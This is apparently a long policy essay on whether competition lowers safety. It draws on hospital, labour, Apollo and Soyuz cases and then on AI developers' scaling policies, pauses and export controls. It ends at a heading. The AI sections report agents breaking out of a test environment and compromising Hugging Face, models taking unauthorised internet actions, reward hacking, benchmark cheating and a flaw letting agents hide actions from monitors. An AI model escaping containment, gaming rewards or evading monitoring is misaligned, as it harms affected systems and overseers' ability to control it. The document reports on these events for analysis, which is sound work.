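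English hospitals show that the effect of competition on safety can depend on its rules. In the 1990s hospitals competed on price, and the public could see their waiting times but not their death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals with more rivals cut their waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. From 2006 the government fixed prices and encouraged patients to choose between hospitals. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates then fell more at hospitals with more competition. The combined evidence suggests that competition is most dangerous when customers can see speed or price but not safety, and when no regulator enforces a minimum safety standard.

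### Labour and pollution standards

The record since the 1980s is mixed on whether trade has led governments to weaken protection for workers and the environment. Countries have no common regulator, so if competition alone drove standards down, the record should show clear weakening.

Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati studied labour rights in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. When other countries weakened their protections, a country tended to weaken its own. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among countries whose standards were already low. A government can therefore join a race to the bottom without changing its laws, for example by sending fewer inspectors. The study can't fully separate the effect of competition from other causes that affect many countries at once, such as a recession or a change in political fashion.

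Layna Mosley and Saika Uno found that, in about 90 developing countries, more trade went with weaker labour rights, but more direct investment by foreign companies went with stronger ones. Later work by Brian Greenhill, Mosley and Aseem Prakash suggests that developing countries tended to have better labour rights when they exported to countries with good labour rights.

The evidence on pollution rules is also mixed. David Konisky studied how strictly American states enforced federal environmental law, and found that they responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. States followed their competitors towards both stricter and weaker enforcement, so competition did not always lower standards.

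In 1999 the political scientist Gareth Porter suggested that poorer countries were often "stuck at the bottom". Rich countries mostly kept their pollution rules, while poorer ones had few effective rules to abandon. He argued that competition discouraged poorer countries from introducing better rules, since each feared losing business to the others. Porter compared countries and industries and did not run a controlled test. But if he is right, studies that look only for falling standards will miss this harm, because a country that would have raised its standards without competition shows no change. Many safety standards for frontier AI do not exist yet, so competition could stop governments from ever adopting them without causing any visible fall in standards.

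Standards can also rise under competition. In *Trading Up* (1995), the American political scientist David Vogel described what he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because the market was too large to give up. Other states could then adopt the same limits at little extra cost to the industry. Germany had a similar effect in Europe in the 1980s. Its carmakers already built cleaner cars for export to America, so stricter European limits gave them an advantage over French and Italian rivals.

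The California effect depends on a large market that can shut out products that fail its tests. It works best for standards on the product itself, because an importer can test a car's exhaust more easily than the conditions in the factory. It could help with AI systems that companies want to sell abroad, but it offers little help with a system that a government builds for its own armed forces or a developer uses only inside its own laboratory.

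### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The race to the Moon resembles the rivalry over AI more closely than any of these cases does. In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets, perhaps with a trip to the Moon. The following month he set a goal of landing there before the end of the decade. The deadline came from the rivalry. In 1967 astronauts from both countries died in new spacecraft, and many people have blamed the hurry.

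On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal in the Apollo 1 spacecraft, less than four weeks before its planned flight. NASA's review board thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire. It listed six conditions that led to the disaster (a sealed cabin filled with pressurised oxygen, large amounts of flammable material, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable coolant pipes, poor means of escape and poor preparations for rescue), but did not include the schedule among them.

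Some of these conditions had little to do with haste. NASA had chosen pure oxygen years before because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler, and had used it on every previous American crewed flight without a fire. Managers had grown so used to it that they did not class the rehearsal as dangerous, and equally confident managers on a slower programme could have run the same test.

Other findings fit better with haste as an explanation. The board criticised the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control. It also found that the contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished. In 1965 a NASA team under General Samuel Phillips had already found that the company's work was late, over budget and poor in quality. A Senate committee concluded in 1968 that the problems Phillips found had not led to the fire, but it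 criticised NASA for failing to tell Congress about them. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule. His recollection is good evidence of the mood at NASA, but not of which decisions would have been different with more time.

The evidence that haste reduced safety is stronger for Soyuz 1. The fullest account in English is Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000). By April 1967 the Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, while the United States had flown ten in its Gemini spacecraft. The first uncrewed Soyuz lost control of its orientation in orbit. The second never launched; its escape rocket fired and set off an explosion on the pad. The third came back with a hole burned through its heat shield. Soviet leaders wanted a success, and the officials in charge approved an ambitious mission in which two crewed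 spacecraft would meet in orbit.

Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One solar panel failed to open and other systems went wrong, so controllers cancelled the second launch and brought him back the next day. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve failed to open properly, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. Investigators concluded that the small parachute meant to pull out the main one had not pulled hard enough. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer in the programme, reports another explanation in his memoirs, which is that workers may have baked the capsule's protective coating without proper covers on the parachute containers, leaving their insides rough and sticky.

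A factory mistake like that could happen in a programme with no rival, but the decision to put a person on board after three failed tests is harder to explain without the political pressure. Another uncrewed flight might have revealed the parachute fault with the loss of only a capsule, and the Soviet Union did fly several uncrewed Soyuz craft before it sent up another crew in October 1968. Siddiqi and other historians doubt a more dramatic story, in which engineers listed 203 faults and Yuri Gagarin tried to stop the flight. That story comes mainly from the recollections of one former KGB officer, and the argument that the flight was rushed does not depend on it.

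Even if schedule pressure contributed to both accidents, competition between states may not have been the cause of that pressure. Official inquiries also found schedule pressure behind the loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, long after the Moon race had ended. Ambitious organisations set themselves deadlines even without a foreign rival. The two Moon-race accidents also differ from a shared hazard, because each country mainly harmed its own astronauts and programme. Each took more than a year and a half to fly a crew in the redesigned craft. Both countries had strong selfish reasons to avoid these losses, but self-interest was not enough to prevent the accidents.

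### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below is a judgement based on two separate criteria. The first is how well a study isolates the effect of competition, which it does by comparing similar people or organisations under more and less competition. The second is how closely a case resembles rivalry between states, in which competitors answer to no common authority, care about who comes first and respond to each other over time.

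| Evidence | Rank for isolating competition | Rank for resembling rivalry between states | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle experiment and survey of scientists | 1 | 5 | Researchers assigned competition at random, but the stakes were small or imaginary |
| Protein structures | 2 | 4 | Teams with less reason to race provide a comparison, and the rivals work in secret |
| English hospitals | 3 | 7 | Hospitals had different numbers of rivals, but one government set the rules |
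| Labour and pollution standards | 4 | 2 | Governments compete without a regulator, but many other things change at once |
| American airlines | 5 | 6 | Deregulation affected all airlines together, and safety inspectors remained |
| AI race game | 6 | 3 | Two rivals respond to each other, but nobody played without a rival |
| Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 | 7 | 1 | Two states raced for prestige, but history offers no version without the race |

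The AI race game is an experiment, but it ranks low for isolating the effect of competition because the researchers varied only the risk. It would rank near the top if they added a group of people who developed the technology alone, for the same payments and at the same risk. Nobody can add such a comparison to the Moon race, so the evidence that most resembles the rivalry between the United States and China will remain the weakest for showing whether competition causes lower safety.

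## Has competition lowered safety at AI developers?

The Protein Data Bank lets outsiders see how well each research team did its work, but AI companies have no equivalent. The evidence about their safety comes from the rules they publish, their conduct, and outsiders' tests and ratings. Rivals' influence is clearest in the rules, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both written what they might do if a competitor were less careful.

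### Rivals in the rulebooks

In 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with conditional ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

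Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. By this account, Anthropic weakened a written rule because of what its rivals might do, as competitors do in a race to the bottom.

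An appendix sets out three promises that depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
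| Rivals are careful | "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments of the same kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard | "strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

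None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a rival that is careless or whose safety work it can't see. The Armstrong model predicts the deepest cuts to safety in that situation. The promise to match careful rivals would suit an assurance game, but it binds Anthropic only if there is evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive developer, American or Chinese, could release Anthropic from it even if that developer were careful.

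The change is smaller than it first looks. Earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though that reassures competitors much less than a promise to pause would. Anthropic also had reasons for the rewrite that had little to do with rivals, such as its finding that fixed lists of required controls were too rigid.

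Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has let the company lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid a race to the bottom, the framework also requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that supports that claim.

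Suppose someone could score safeguards out of 10, and OpenAI's scored 8. If a rival released a comparable system with safeguards at 5, OpenAI could lower its own to 6 and still be above that rival. If a newcomer then released one at 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. A company that kept following this rule could end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful developer in the world. The condition on overall risk may not prevent this, because once one dangerous system is public, each company can reason that a second adds little risk.

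The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). In its accounts of releasing its most dangerous model in 2026, OpenAI described stricter safeguards rather than an adjustment under the clause. But even in ordinary decisions about whether a model is ready, the framework calls for OpenAI's safety advisers to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about those models' protections.

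Companies also loosen rules for other reasons. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers because it thought persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI did not mention competitors in that explanation, so counting every weakened rule as an effect of racing would overstate the effect.

### Shorter tests and overloaded checks

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. This is the most direct public claim that competition shortened safety work at a frontier developer, but it comes mostly from unnamed sources and covers only one company.

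OpenAI had another explanation for faster testing. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with these updates, alongside slower studies by experts. A small update may need less testing than a new model, and computers can run tests in hours that once took people weeks. However, automated tests mainly find dangers that someone thought to test for. The number of days spent on testing is therefore a poor measure of care without a record of what testers had time to find.

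Testing less often can even be an improvement. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

Anthropic has since given a clearer example of development outpacing safety checks. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and earns rewards for success. In some environments, a model can earn the reward by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by the spring of 2026 it was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed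 correct warnings as false alarms. When the company finally checked its environments properly, it flagged more than a tenth of those in use.

A company gains little by inventing such an admission, so this one is good evidence that haste weakened a safeguard. It doesn't show why Anthropic was in a hurry. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but that statement is general and doesn't describe what happened that spring.

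### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed the breakout, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work.

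| Developer and time | What prompted it | What stopped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs of reward hacking in a training run | Nothing stopped; the company discarded recent training | 3 days of training |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments and accidental training on models' written reasoning | Changes to RL environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence about a new model, Astra | RL training of models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
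| Anthropic, August | The break-ins during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model that reached the internet | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's first pause was the first time the company had stopped part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra might be its first model to cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release, so a written rule supported the decision to slow down.

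OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) suggests that the company developed Astra before its rules were ready. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level, the company was still promising a revision. Its closer monitoring had covered the work it considered riskiest but not every use of models with tools.

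The August post describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The large training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though some smaller experiments remained on hold. A two-week pause is a little more than a tenth of the four-month gap Epoch AI measured between the best closed and open models, so OpenAI could take one without much risk of being overtaken from abroad.

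Anthropic's August pause was narrower than some coverage implied. Nolan (2026) described it as a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic said it had paused higher-risk RL environments, most of which had resumed by the end of the month. Starting in April, before the break-ins, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers from work that earns money to security, reliability and privacy, and halted most new product features. Most of the teams returned to their usual work by early summer.

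In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training, and during the pause it set teams of agents to try to escape its defences. They found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the pause as 11 days, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

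The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. It is unclear how much time OpenAI lost, but outside testers were reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the delay did not stop the product line for long.

These decisions count against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no company can slow down until everyone does. OpenAI paused without an agreement with Anthropic, and neither waited for a Chinese company to stop. The pauses are much weaker evidence that the companies had been careful enough. Most followed a failure, as the redesigns of Apollo and Soyuz did, and a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has selfish reasons to stop. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge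 would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). None of the pauses lasted long enough to test whether a company would hold back while a rival overtook it.

### A letter and an accord

The open letter Pacing the Frontier, published in July, called for more coordination over the speed of development, which a single company can't provide. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs companies and governments to agree on a process that others can check. Its August pause was pacing within a company. Signing the letter didn't require anyone to slow development, so the signatures are weak evidence of what a company would give up.

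On 29 September, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, describes the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to oversee that monitoring, have an outside body assess its safety practices, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the results. The Center thinks these steps go little further than what frontier developers had already promised. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

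The accord came about two months after the summer's incidents and requires no delay. Its most useful provision may be a promise that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei, who called in September for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development, thinks the government would have to grant a narrow waiver for such talks. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. It is uncertain whether the accord protects the meetings from such claims. If it doesn't, antitrust law could stop the companies from agreeing to end the race.

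### Ratings, test results and spending

The best-known rating of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the latest edition, from summer 2026, seven experts graded nine companies (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. The industry did badly on preparing for dangers to human survival, and companies had reversed earlier positions on military use and other red lines. In the same week, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) covered a third-party review, probably the same index, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

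Such a review can show that commitments weakened, but not that competition was the cause. Anthropic and the lowest-ranked American companies compete in the same markets and face the same Chinese rivals, so the pressure they share can't explain why one scores much better than another. Leadership, staff and customers may matter as much as competition. The index also relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that writes good reports may score well without having safer models.

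Tests of the models avoid that problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker with 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to score well in 0.8 per cent of cases, two Anthropic models in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. However, two other Google models best resisted malicious instructions hidden in documents, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts only 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time. Nvidia's open model was the worst, at 94.3 per cent.

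Customers want models that finish their tasks honestly and don't follow strangers' instructions, so competition could improve safety on these measures. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Such a race may reduce faults that customers notice, but probably not dangers that fall mostly on other people. The tracker is too new to show whether models have become safer or more dangerous.

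Spending would be a more direct measure. Yearly figures for the share of staff and computing power each developer devotes to safety would at least show whether that share falls as rivals get closer. The companies' accounts of 2026 contain only isolated figures. OpenAI said its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the models being monitored, and Anthropic gave the number of engineers it moved. A stated share can also mislead. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. The team broke up within a year, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it had never received that much.

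The 20 per cent figure is still useful as a rough estimate of how much extra computing power one safeguard requires. In the Armstrong model, a team's temptation to cut safety depends on how much capability it gives up for safety. Needing a fifth more computing power is a real burden but a manageable one, and it applies to only some of a company's work.

Experts believe that competition is dangerous. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems tied for the highest expected severity, with a mean of 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of such competition causing catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval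 12.0 to 21.6) if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and at between 5 and 10 per cent if they took pragmatic measures.

A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so the percentages are not estimates of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Their definition also combines competition between companies and competition between states in a single item, so the result can't show which matters more.

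### Chinese developers and regulators

Chinese companies face binding rules before launching many public AI services. Under the government's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Technical requirements from 2024 include checking that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and that at least 90 per cent of its sampled answers are acceptable. Much of this concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. The Interim Measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover the kind of internal training that OpenAI paused.

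Official guidance in China increasingly addresses the dangers that worry American developers. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI. In *State of AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, described growing official attention to severe risks and a rapid increase in Chinese safety research. But neither guidance nor research papers show how carefully a company tests its own models.

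Chinese companies' safety promises resemble American ones but are less detailed. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. By the end of 2025, the leading Chinese commercial developers had published nothing as detailed for their own models, so there was no equivalent of Anthropic's appendix to show what they would do if an American rival were careless.

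Some Chinese models do poorly on safety tests. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that a DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. In Gray Swan's tracker, models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and the American company Nvidia were among the worst for cheating. The tracker also found that open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, regardless of country. Part of the apparent gap between Chinese and American models may therefore be due to whether they are open or closed.

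Rivalry with the United States may have influenced Chinese developers' choice to release models openly. They have fewer advanced chips for serving customers, partly because of American export controls, and an open release lets others run the model on their own machines. But open release also wins users and reputation in a crowded home market, and Meta released open models without a chip shortage. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

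The clearest loosening of a Chinese rule came between the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures and the final version in July. The draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Under the final version, they only had to take effective steps to improve it. The final version also exempted research not offered to the public and put more emphasis on encouraging innovation. ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the draft, and Chinese officials had good reason to fear falling behind. But they also faced a weak economy and complaints from Chinese companies and scholars, so the timing is consistent with rivalry with the United States but doesn't prove that rivalry caused the change.

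Scrutiny can also improve Chinese developers' safety practices without any change in the rivalry. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with little information about its safety. The company added more in the peer-reviewed paper on R1 that Nature published that September, partly in response to the reviewers.

### Is the race partly rhetoric?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge questioned the claim that the United States and China are racing for superintelligence and that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing such a goal, and argued that the claim itself could be dangerous because it encourages governments to dismiss cooperation and accept risks they would otherwise refuse. He and Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if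 no race was under way.

AI companies have reasons to describe AI development as a race with China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government for relief from state AI laws and wide freedom to train on copyrighted material, citing competition from China for both requests. A company with purely commercial motives would have made the same argument. China's main domestic AI programme, AI Plus, which the government set out in August 2025, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services. That would be an odd priority if the government expected whoever built the most powerful system first to win a sudden and final victory.

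Chinese companies may be racing even if their government isn't. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that the company's main goal was artificial general intelligence, and DeepSeek's founder had described the same aim. The Chinese government could also change course quickly, and much of its military work is secret. That secrecy isn't evidence of a race, but American officials have to plan for possibilities as well as for what they can prove.

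A false story about Chinese AI programmes can tempt American executives to shorten their tests as much as a true one. But if the story is false, better information about those programmes could reduce the pressure without any agreement to slow down.

Nobody has shown how much of that pressure comes from China. OpenAI published its clause about careless rivals three months after DeepSeek's R1 shook American share prices, and two months after xAI released Grok 3. The clause would apply equally to either company, and Anthropic's promises also refer to competitors without distinguishing foreign from American ones. An early release can win customers, impress investors and help a company claim that it is keeping the United States ahead. Because all three motives favour releasing early, we can't tell from an early release which of them was necessary.

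A better test would compare many releases by the same developers. For each release, researchers would need the date training ended, the checks the company planned, the checks it completed, and what its managers believed at the time about their rivals' plans. Researchers could then see whether companies skipped more checks when a domestic competitor was about to release a model, when a Chinese competitor was, or when they were raising money themselves. The results would still be uncertain, because companies learn to automate their tests, later models are more dangerous, and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in change everyone's behaviour at once. The companies hold most of these records. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could collect them, but the companies would have to let them publish what they find.

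## Does a technological lead buy time for safety?

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, which was too short for a Chinese developer to catch up. A country with a long lead could slow down for longer and still finish its safety work before its rival caught up. Dario Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in September 2026 and used it to support both slowing down at home and restricting what China can buy.

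### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since about the summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, so their abilities could grow faster than developers' understanding of them. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but behaved no better could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

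He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and used it to make models behave as intended. Training would continue during that time, but more slowly.

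The plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law hinders this. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but it can't take the other two alone.

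Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them, skip the safety work and gain the power to dominate them militarily (Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). He therefore wants the United States to withhold advanced chips from China, stop chip smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models. He urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still proposes to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

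The argument needs five premises:

1. The lead is long enough for useful safety work.
2. Export controls can preserve the lead or widen it.
3. China can't quickly close the gap by stealing or copying American models.
4. American developers would spend the extra time on safety.
5. Trying to stay ahead doesn't create a danger as bad as the one it prevents.

### How much time the lead is worth

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that the United States leads China by roughly four to six months. If a follower keeps up its pace, a four-month lead allows four months of delay in total, whether the leader stops completely for four months or works at half speed for eight. Amodei hopes for one or two years. Today's lead would provide between a sixth and a half of that, and the rest would have to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down too. A follower that relies on copying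 might slow down when the leader does, which would give the leader somewhat more time.

Amodei's two aims also conflict. Each month the leader spends on safety shortens its lead by a month, so a country can't use its lead for safety and also keep it as large as possible. It could save the lead until its models are close to being dangerous, when safety researchers would learn the most from them, but it would have to recognise that moment. OpenAI developed Astra before its rules for such a model were ready, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that wait too long no longer want to stop.

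Bauschard asks which technology the lead is supposed to be in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival has more robots, more factories and better drones. This weakens Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would bring military domination, since a drone fleet also needs minerals, factories and trained crews. It also makes it harder to persuade people to accept a slowdown. American generals who think they are behind in drones won't feel they have months to spare, even if an American model is ahead on a benchmark.

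### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has since loosened some of these limits and tightened others. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It capped sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States. But NDTV reported in September 2026 that China had avoided the H200 to develop its own chip industry.

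Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule against this, which the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them for such a customer. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies.

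The limit equals the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its more advanced ones, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about seven months to do the training computation that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, and about seven years for GPT-5. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips at one site without a licence. The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, so a company may still be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for a large training run but adequate for experiments or for serving customers.

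The rule may be hard to enforce. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law. Companies could cite this to challenge the rule in court. Enforcement also depends on relations with China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. After Bessent complained that the department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need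 for missiles and drones.

Congress may go further. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* lists four bills that Republican committee chairmen want to add to the annual defence bill. Amodei supports three of them. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip licences, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track where their chips go.

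The evidence that controls work is stronger for chips than for models. Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would reach 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*. Anthropic campaigns for stricter controls, so it is not a neutral source, and the figure leaves out other Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's share could also fall without it making fewer chips, if Nvidia's capacity grew faster. Chinese companies' efforts to smuggle and rent American chips are better evidence of a shortage, since they would have less reason to do either if domestic chips were good and plentiful.

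Yet Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones, and Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less training computation, so a large lead in chips can produce only a small lead in capability. Without the export controls the gap might be even smaller, though nobody can observe this. The controls may also matter more in future. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a country with more chips can run more of these systems, and its lead in chips could turn into a growing lead in models. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chips. Its government passed up the H200, which suggests that catching up next year is not its only goal.

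### Theft and copying

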